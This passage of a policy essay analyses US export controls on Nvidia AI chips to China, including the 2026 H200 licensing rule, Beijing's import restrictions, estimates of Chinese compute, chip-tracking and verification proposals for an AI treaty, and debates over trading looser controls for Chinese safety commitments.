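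On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS would consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not.

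The seller has to meet several conditions:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list remote users from China and several other countries.

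Chinese-owned data centres outside China still faced a presumption of denial.

A separate presidential proclamation imposed the 25 percent charge. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan through the United States on their way to China, so the government can charge an import tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, suggests that making this tariff possible may be one purpose of the tests.

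Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but didn't explain why.

Trump still expects to sell China better chips eventually. In a November interview from Shenzhen, he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", once something newer had replaced them (The Straits Times, *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). He had less than two and a half years left in office, so the decision may fall to his successor. Congress may also intervene. The AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales, has reached the final negotiations over the annual defence bill.

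### Beijing's limits on purchases

Beijing restricted the H200 almost as soon as Washington allowed it. In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy it "unless necessary". In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers, perhaps fewer than 200,000 among all buyers. The companies were to use the H200s to train models and to prefer Chinese chips for running them.

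Very few H200s have reached mainland China. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for import approval.

The size of that stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts licensed sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion in the quarter to late October. CNA's prices imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in China a year ago. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy servers with only about 64,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the other chips earlier or not yet counted them as sales, or the two unnamed people who gave Reuters the stockpile figure may have been wrong.

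Beijing, rather than weak demand, kept Nvidia's H200 out of China. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no exception to the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Estimates of Chinese computing power

Licensed purchases make up only a small part of China's computing power. The best public breakdown, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak 8-bit speed.

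| Source of computing power | Estimate, in H100s | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The smuggling figures are much less reliable. ChinaTalk raised its smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single indictment of executives at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling through 2025 at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

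Counting in H100s also understates what some chips can do. The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

China's total has grown quickly since April. According to the Russian news site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress now puts it at 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million rented, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. As a rough check, Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official Chinese figure of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which the newspaper does not specify. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China was 1.8 million a few months later.

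Rented chips matter disproportionately for frontier AI because they include newer hardware in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that they made up about a fifth of all Chinese computing power but a third of what labs could use to train the most advanced models. If BIS enforces its new rule on remote access, Chinese labs will have more use for the H200s that Beijing has been turning away.

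### What the volume cap does to the balance

A 50 percent cap still allows a large change in the balance between the United States and China. CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s under the cap, and that Chinese factories will make the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026. The H100 and H200 have the same total processing performance (TPP), so the figures are the same in H100 equivalents.

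For American production, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 6.89 million B300s, or their equivalent, in 2026. The B300 is a Blackwell chip. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, the figure ChinaTalk uses for the similar B200, that makes about 17.2 million H100s. The ratio of new American to new Chinese computing power is then:

without H200 sales: 17.2 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 44 to 1

with H200 sales up to the cap: 17.2 ÷ (0.39 + 0.89) ≈ 13 to 1

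Full use of the cap would reduce the American advantage in that year's supply by more than two-thirds. If Beijing let in only 200,000 chips, the ratio would be about 29 to 1. These ratios leave out smuggled and rented chips and count only the chips each country added that year.

Sales under the cap would also give China only a one-time increase in computing power if the cap stayed limited to older chips. The cap is half of American customers' total H200 purchases, which will barely grow because those customers have mostly stopped buying the chip. CNAS accepts that the American lead would widen again if American computing power kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed.

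The restriction to old chips protects the American lead. If Washington applied the same formula to every new chip at once and China bought up to its cap, China would get one chip for every two that American customers bought, and the ratio would fall towards 2 to 1. McGuire calculates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that extending the formula to the GB300, another Blackwell product, could allow sales of 2.5 million chips in 2027 and increase China's additions that year by over 1,000 percent. Selling Blackwells later, as Trump has suggested, would reduce the damage to the American lead, but the cap would be higher because American customers will have bought many more Blackwells by then.

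### The case for selling finished chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case in his Senate testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026). He argued that the United States is best served when the world builds AI on American technology. He has also warned that a complete ban would push China to develop its own chips. Nvidia would profit from the sales he recommends.

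So far, there is little evidence that Nvidia needs the Chinese market. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of its revenue in the last quarter, and total revenue still doubled over the year to $115.8 billion. Huang has put the potential market at $50 billion, but American companies can reach it only if Beijing lets them.

The argument about dependence is stronger. Chinese developers have built their training systems around CUDA, Nvidia's software, so moving to Huawei's chips takes time and work. Many large Chinese companies still rely on CUDA, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. But this reliance has lasted through years of tightening controls, so it isn't obvious that more sales are needed to sustain it. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950.

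Supporters also say that a ban helps Beijing. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that China would rather have its companies buy inferior domestic chips, and that the American ban had been making them do so. The claim about China's preference has proved correct. When Washington lifted the ban, Beijing kept the chips out itself. TrendForce (2026), a market research company, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of China's market for high-end AI chips this year.

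But if Beijing will protect Huawei's market anyway, American chip sales cannot do much to weaken Huawei. ITIF could reply that Beijing would have been less protective if Washington had never imposed controls. That is probably true to some extent, but China already wanted independence when it set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first chip controls.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes a different argument. It holds that strict controls made sense if a short lead could bring permanent dominance, but that AI progress had levelled off, so the controls were no longer worth the lost sales. The claim of a plateau now looks wrong, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos two months later. The paper is right that the value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving, but that now supports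 the case against sales.

### The case against

Opponents argue first that chip sales would help China catch up. CNAS points out that Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their main bottleneck, and that 890,000 H200s would nearly match all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China would use the chips to train models, which Beijing has chosen to allow, while Huawei kept the growing market for running them. Sales on those terms would create little of the Chinese dependence on American chips that the United States wants.

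Still, a large change in the ratio of US to Chinese computing power may have only a small effect on the gap between the two countries' models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a sixteenfold advantage produces a lead of only half a year, halving the advantage might shorten the lead only slightly. Nobody knows the exact relationship, and it could change as labs use more computing power to automate their own research.

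The second objection is that the chips would reach China's army. BIS requires sellers to certify that no military user will get them, but McGuire observes that the likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon classifies as a Chinese military company. Cloud companies can also give the army remote access to the chips. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from the Chinese army were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

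This is good evidence that the certifications will not work. It is weaker evidence that sales would make the army much stronger, because the army could already get priority on domestic chips and probably has access to smuggled ones. A few tens of thousands of chips would help a lot with many military tasks. The sales would make the biggest difference to commercial labs, which need hundreds of thousands.

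A third problem is limited supply, because the factories that make the H200 also make Blackwells. TSMC's chief executive has said that its advanced capacity is about three times short of demand, so sellers could hardly promise honestly that exports to China would not reduce the supply for American customers. CNAS and McGuire both doubt that BIS could enforce such a promise, and McGuire concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips at all.

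### Whether sales would make China a more willing partner

Selling China finished chips partly addresses Beijing's complaint that the controls deny China peaceful technology, since a Chinese hospital or university can use an H200 no matter where the chip's designer is based. The sales do much less to address the complaint that Washington wants to keep China behind, and supporters of the sales have described them in ways that confirm that complaint.

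BIS wrote in January that the conditions were meant to keep the buyer's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities. Trump called the chips he had allowed "sort of semi-obsolete". Huang, the most prominent American advocate of selling to China, told senators that the United States should always get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that even the friendliest position in Washington would keep China behind the United States.

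Selling China chips without the tools to make them would treat it as a customer of the regime, much like the United Arab Emirates, which had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted reactors without enrichment. The proposals for co-leadership instead ask China to act as a guarantor, a role closer to that of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which all learned to enrich uranium themselves.

China might accept a similar split between chips and tools if it had a say in it, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty. Even then, a freeze on tools would favour Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which already have better chip factories.

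Chip sales could still help China with one of a co-guarantor's tasks, supplying computing power to countries that abstain. BIS's rule keeps the H200s out of Chinese data centres abroad, but McGuire expects that Chinese companies would build those centres with Chinese chips, which they would need less at home once they had H200s there.

Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that this is not enough. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) attributes the refusal to repeated controls, from which Chinese companies have learned that Washington can withdraw access abruptly. CNAS suggested in January that Beijing might be keeping its options open before a summit with Trump. But the restrictions on large imports outlasted the summits of May, September and November, so the refusal now seems less likely to be a simple bargaining tactic.

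Beijing apparently values independence in chipmaking more than the use of American chips. To support that independence, Washington would have to loosen its controls on chipmaking tools, which is the concession American officials are least willing to make.

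## Counting chips when one party is under export controls

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's AI computing power ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100s. The difference of 3 million is sixty times the 50,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over three weeks. An agreement to limit training would need a much more accurate count, which the US chip controls make harder to get.

Most restraint proposals start with chips because nobody can train a frontier model without them and only a few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

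### From the factory to the training run

The accounting would begin at the factory, which would report how many AI chips it made and give each a serial number. A registry would record who owned each chip and where it was. Owners would report sales, moves and breakages. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. The result is a balance much like the one that nuclear inspectors draw up for uranium:

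missing chips = chips made − chips retired − chips found at declared sites

This shows where the chips are but not how they are being used, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centre operators also account for their chip-hours. Operators would declare their jobs, and a verifier would rerun some of them in a data centre that both sides trusted, to show that too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

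Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, and its operator can account for 95 percent of their time. The other 5 percent comes to 360,000 chip-hours a month, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to exceed the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty but only about 1 percent of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, so a lower limit requires more complete accounting.

Software can also guess what a chip is doing from signs such as power consumption and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that this kind of software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator trying to disguise the work.

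Hardware can both report what chips do and limit it. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The group could still send out text answers, but it couldn't exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling breaks the link between the factory's records and the registry. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a shell company or distributor usually imports chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. One shipment can contain 10,000 chips.

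American prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on 1 October and accuse him of sending China servers worth more than $300 million with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

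*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Megaspeed says it obeys the export laws and will cooperate with the authorities, and Nvidia's chief executive says there is no evidence of diversion. The allegations are unproven, but even if they are false, the length of the inquiry suggests that American officials had no quick way to check where a large customer's chips were.

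Some of the restricted chips in China are easy to find in documents. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other Chinese documents and found projects worth $3.2 billion that involved restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The organisations behind them included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures backed by local governments. Some projects were only plans, so the total doesn't show how many chips arrived. Still, Beijing could probably compile much of a list of the chips if it wanted to.

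China has little reason to show Washington a list of its smuggled chips, because the serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the sellers. Owners also have a reason not to report their Nvidia chips to Beijing, which has discouraged buying them. A joint regime would probably need an amnesty for chips that owners declared by a certain date. But the US Senate has passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

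Without an amnesty, inspectors could still estimate the number of smuggled Nvidia chips by subtraction. Nvidia knows how many it has sold, so if every owner outside China declared its chips, most of the rest would presumably be in China. The estimate would not show where the chips are, and it would depend on honest declarations from the countries that smugglers use.

### Chips made in China

Subtraction does not work for Huawei's chips unless China opens its factories' records, because the United States and its allies cannot otherwise inspect Huawei's orders from SMIC. When Huawei reportedly used shell companies to order 2 million dies from TSMC, the orders at least left records in Taiwan.

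China has reasons to hide its chip output whether it is high or low. A high figure would encourage Washington to tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Congress is already considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A low figure would reveal how much China still needs foreign chips and weaken its position in negotiations.

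Full production records would also reveal suppliers, which Washington could then sanction. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards self-sufficiency in chips, according to The Cipher Brief. Foreign owners of Huawei's Ascend chips also have a reason not to disclose them, because BIS has warned that using the chips anywhere may break American rules.

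Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that a technologically independent China poses a greater risk of "strategic surprise". But he thinks the United States could not have kept China dependent indefinitely. Even so, the controls have given China's chip industry reasons for secrecy it would not otherwise have had.

### The Chip Security Act and the H20

American lawmakers have tried to curb smuggling by making exported chips easier to locate. In May 2025, a bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act, whose original version would have required chipmakers to include location technology in AI chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

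The method that is hardest to evade measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance in km = response time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip on Hainan, in China's far south, would be almost 2,000 kilometres away and would need about 20 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive much sooner. The weak point is the secret key that proves the chip's identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

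According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team built a working version of chip tracking for the H100 in a few weeks. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of a chip-tracking bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

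The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version does not require companies to install tracking or remote shutdown technology. Companies could rely on site inspections or sworn statements instead. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but it had not become law by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) appeared.

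Foster originally wanted to go further than the bill, telling Reuters before it came out that chips without a proper export licence should not be able to start up. He plans to propose a similar licence requirement next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company and demanded that it explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden functions through which an outsider could track or control the chip. The regulator's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors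 or kill switches.

The regulator published no evidence of such a function in the H20, and Beijing also wanted to protect Huawei's market. But the suspicion wasn't absurd, because an American lawmaker had openly proposed chips that would not start without American permission, and the White House had called that same month for exploring location checks to keep chips out of "countries of concern". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. This is unlikely to reassure Chinese buyers, since they would have to rely on the American legal system for that process.

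The dispute would make it hard to use the same devices in a joint regime. Chips that reported their positions to Nvidia or BIS would give Washington a map of Chinese data centres that could be used to choose targets in a war. Chinese officials would also suspect that whoever could locate the chips could switch them off. Locating a chip and switching it off are separate functions, and a timing check only requires the chip to send a reply. But to confirm that the chip did nothing else, Chinese engineers would have to examine Nvidia's design in detail, which Nvidia is unlikely to want.

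### A device that both governments can examine

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed device that would put a second processor in a sealed case with an AI chip. The second processor would monitor what goes into and out of the chip, and could count operations or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The AI chip would stop working if anyone tampered with the case.

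Foster's licence check would enforce BIS's rules on chips. A FlexHEG could instead enforce rules that both governments had agreed on, using a design that both had examined. But examination might miss a well-hidden flaw. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

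One proposal is for engineers from both sides to design the device together and justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a flaw. If the governments don't trust each other enough for that, each side could build its own processor to the same specification, and the chip would work only while the two processors gave matching results. The processors could sit inside nested cases, one from each side.

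Two processors would make it hard for either government to secretly exempt its own chips from the rules. They seem less useful against sabotage, because a processor rigged to give a different answer from the other would lock the chip. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger if one bloc makes the processor for the other's chips, since hidden flaws in its licensing mechanism could unexpectedly restrict those chips. They are more comfortable with each side making the sealed case for the other's chips, because each would want a case that the other could not open.

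Both governments would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a random sample of about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had altered *n* devices, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling finds at least one altered device is 63 percent if there are 1,000 of them and more than 99 percent if there are 5,000, but only 1 percent if there are 10. Sampling would probably expose an attempt to equip a secret training cluster, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a model, for which one altered device might be enough.

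The chip controls would interfere with this work too. An American engineer who helped SMIC install the devices would probably need a licence from BIS.

No working FlexHEG exists yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If work began now, the devices would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then most of China's AI chips will probably come from Chinese factories, which would install the devices only if Beijing told them to.

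Inspections could start much sooner, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for immature technology. An inspector who counts chips in person does not have to rely on data from the chips themselves. But a government that fears espionage may object to foreign inspectors even more than to foreign software.

### Records and tools that the controls created

Without the chip controls, a joint regime would start with far fewer records. BIS has already defined which chips matter for AI, and Scher and Thiergart cite its rules as an example of how a treaty could exclude other chips. They add that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part in monitoring.

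Licensing also produces the kind of information a registry needs. Lau and colleagues cite records, released by a House committee chairman on 19 November, showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, but officials knew who was supposed to receive them.

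Pressure over smuggling has also produced tracking tools. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a start but only a small share of those in use.

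In China's case, these tools mostly solve a problem that the export controls created. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia chips freely, they would have no need to smuggle them, and ordinary sales records would show most of the chips they had. But a regime that denied chips to terrorists, or to states that refused inspection, would also lead to smuggling and would need ways to catch it.

The greater difficulty is that the records and the software serve only one government. Washington would have to share licence files and serial numbers with Beijing, and Beijing would have to do the same for Huawei's chips. The chip definitions would be easiest to share, because anyone can work out a chip's TPP from its published speed. After the H20 dispute, Beijing is unlikely to accept Nvidia's tracking software in Chinese data centres. It might accept the software elsewhere if it could see the results,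 for example if a Malaysian data centre reported to a joint body as well as to BIS.

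## Proposals to trade looser controls for Chinese commitments

Looser export controls might give Beijing a reason to accept limits on AI, which better ways to count chips would not. In a "chips for safety" deal, Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety or nonproliferation, much as it traded sanctions relief and reactors for Chinese promises on exports in the 1990s. The published plans differ over which side must act first, and some that sound like such a deal offer China no chips.

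### What each proposal offers

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in January 2023 but argued in a 2026 New York Times essay that they had failed and that the United States and China needed an agreement on AI safety. Under the plan he described to The Wire China, Washington would keep the controls for now and open talks, then consider loosening or removing the controls if the talks needed a "sweetener". In return, both governments would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow open-weight versions. Mallaby expects all other countries to sign up because none has its own full set of AI technology.

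He admits that his evidence about China is thin. It comes from an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, in which people repeatedly raised AI safety unprompted. His own Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration. But the plan mainly requires Beijing to want powerful AI kept away from criminals, which is more plausible than Beijing favoring caution in general.

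An opinion writer in the South China Morning Post made a related proposal in 2025, just after the two governments had cut their tariffs. Trump and Xi would sign a conditional AI safety treaty, whose limits would apply only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of national safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe. Governments would enforce the limits by controlling computing power "on equal terms", and this would replace Washington's unilateral hardware controls after both countries had signed.

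In *The AI Deal of the Century?* (RealClearWire, 2025), AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy proposes that the US and China both give up building superintelligence but continue to compete in commercial AI. He offers China no chips. He would put location trackers on all AI chips and, if necessary, threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the ban. The only "carrot" he identifies is that many Chinese academics, and some officials, already fear the technology. Washington would still be giving up something valuable, since China would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence.

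O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which used the American lead in nuclear technology to promise help with its peaceful uses while reducing its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI for similar ends. They would offer access to chips to states that join their group and accept its rules. China might conceivably join, but a group led by democracies would be very unlikely to make it a co-leader.

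MIRI's draft treaty sets out the most complete exchange. China would accept foreign inspectors and a limit on AI training, and could then buy American chips for monitored sites.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is the demand at the Geneva talks of May 2024 that Washington lift the controls. Singer's account of the talks mentions no Chinese commitment in return. Xi also raised the controls regularly with President Biden, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings. But China's Foreign Ministry did not mention export controls when it listed eight results of the September 2026 summit, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chan thinks Beijing has become more confident in its own chip industry. If so, Beijing probably values looser controls less than it did in Geneva.

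Mallaby and the South China Morning Post writer both want talks to start before Washington changes the controls. This makes sense for the United States, because if China already had equal access to chips, it would be better able to race and have less reason to accept limits. Beijing worries that if it makes commitments first, Washington will be slow to do its part. After China's 1997 promise on Iran, it waited nearly ten years for a contract to buy American reactors.

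### Which commitments Washington could check

A Chinese commitment is worth looser controls only if Washington can tell whether China is keeping it. The table ranks five possible commitments by how easily outsiders could check them without inspectors in China, easiest first. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows differ little.

| Chinese commitment | What outsiders could see | What they could miss |
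|---|---|---|
| Not publishing dangerous open-weight models | Every public release, which anyone can download and test | Weights that a lab passes on privately |
| Licensing exports of Huawei's Ascend chips | Chips in foreign data centres, and cloud services that Huawei advertises | Small shipments, and computing power rented from inside China |
| Testing models before release | How a released model behaves | Whether the lab tested it honestly |
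| Reporting serious incidents | Incidents that harm someone abroad | Incidents that never become known outside the lab |
| Limiting training runs | Large data centres and their power use | What the chips are calculating |

The commitment on open-weight models is the easiest to check. It is also the one a nonproliferation regime needs most, because only Beijing can stop Chinese labs from publishing. Some of those labs may already be moving away from open models. The chief executive of a Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he was not sure how much longer it could keep its models open. But Washington could detect a forbidden model only after its release, when everyone else who wanted it could have downloaded it too.

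The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby that the nuclear comparison fails on this point. A bomb looks different from a civilian reactor, but AI's harmful and harmless uses are hard to separate in a treaty.

One answer is to define danger by what a model can do. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, proposes testing each frontier model before release against three agreed red lines. The model should not be able to improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Engineers from both countries would first settle how to measure these abilities. Andrade counts only about two dozen organisations at the frontier in the two countries, few enough for officials to summon their heads by name. The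 proposal answers much of Goldsmith's objection, though a published model that passes the tests can become dangerous later if someone retrains it.

Washington should be careful not to concede too much for the other commitments. A promise to restrict Ascend exports would be valuable only once Huawei had surplus chips. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for incident reporting without any announced change to the chip controls.

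Limits on training are the hardest to check because they depend on a full count of China's chips. Looser export controls would help a little with that count, since chips that Nvidia sold openly would have known buyers, but they would not reveal the chips China makes for itself.

### The case against paying

Singer wrote in May 2026 that Washington should reject any chips-for-safety deal, as it had in 2024, and that a grand bargain was "neither realistic nor desirable". He wants narrow talks about extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. The two sides could compare how they organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but would withhold any specialist knowledge of biology and the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

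The case for Singer's approach is that both countries gain from better tests, so neither has to offer the other a concession. Events since May support him. Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle on military AI, and none of the announced terms involved chips. However, the agreements do not require China to enforce a rule on anyone. Someone who favours a trade could accept Singer's whole agenda and still ask how Washington would persuade Beijing to block a popular Chinese model.

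A related objection is that China should manage these risks in its own interest anyway. Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Mallaby himself predicts that when Chinese labs have a model like Claude Mythos, Beijing will restrict it to protect Chinese networks. Loosening export controls in exchange for restrictions that China would impose anyway would waste American leverage. It might also delay those restrictions, because Beijing would have a reason to withhold measures it could trade.

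Mallaby replies that China's interest may stop at its border. Beijing could restrict such a model at home but tolerate the export of open-weight versions, because these would destabilise Western networks. This strategy seems a little implausible, since Chinese criminals could download the same files. But a weaker version of the reply is convincing, namely that a government that wants its AI companies to win foreign users may well accept risks to foreigners that it would not accept at home. Washington would then have a reason to loosen chip controls in exchange for limits on exporting and publishing models, but not for rules inside China.

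Trading chips for safety commitments could also invite further demands. In the 1990s Chinese officials learned to treat some nonproliferation promises as favours that they could withdraw when Washington annoyed them. Beijing might likewise ask for something in return for each new safety measure, and might let old ones lapse when it wanted something. A deal could limit this by setting out in advance which chips went with which commitments. But AI changes quickly, so within a year or two the two governments would probably face a danger that the deal didn't cover.

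NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, objects more harshly, arguing that Beijing favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, knowing that American companies would mostly obey the rules. It compares China to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. This assumes the worst about Chinese intentions, though China's record on missile exports gives some grounds for suspicion. The objection is much stronger against limits on training, where cheating would be hard to detect, than against a ban on publishing dangerous models, since a Chinese lab could hardly publish a model in secret.

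McGuire objects that a trade now would give up the controls while their value to Washington is still rising. He told Mallaby that the chip shortage will hurt China more as AI systems need more computing power, and more still if American labs restrict their models, making them harder to copy by distillation.

Chatham House's expert comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) takes the opposite view. It says that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are steadily weakening the controls, and that American policy is too erratic for allies to plan around. It recommends adding other layers of control, such as checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and what queries they can run.

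If McGuire is right, Washington should keep the controls, whereas Chatham House's analysis implies that it should trade them for commitments soon. But Beijing can read the same analysis and would offer less. The best choice may differ for chips and chipmaking tools. Old chips lose their value quickly, so there is little point in saving permission to sell H200s for a later negotiation. Controls on chipmaking tools will probably stay valuable for longer, at least until China has a reliable lithography machine of its own.

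### What easing has bought since 2025

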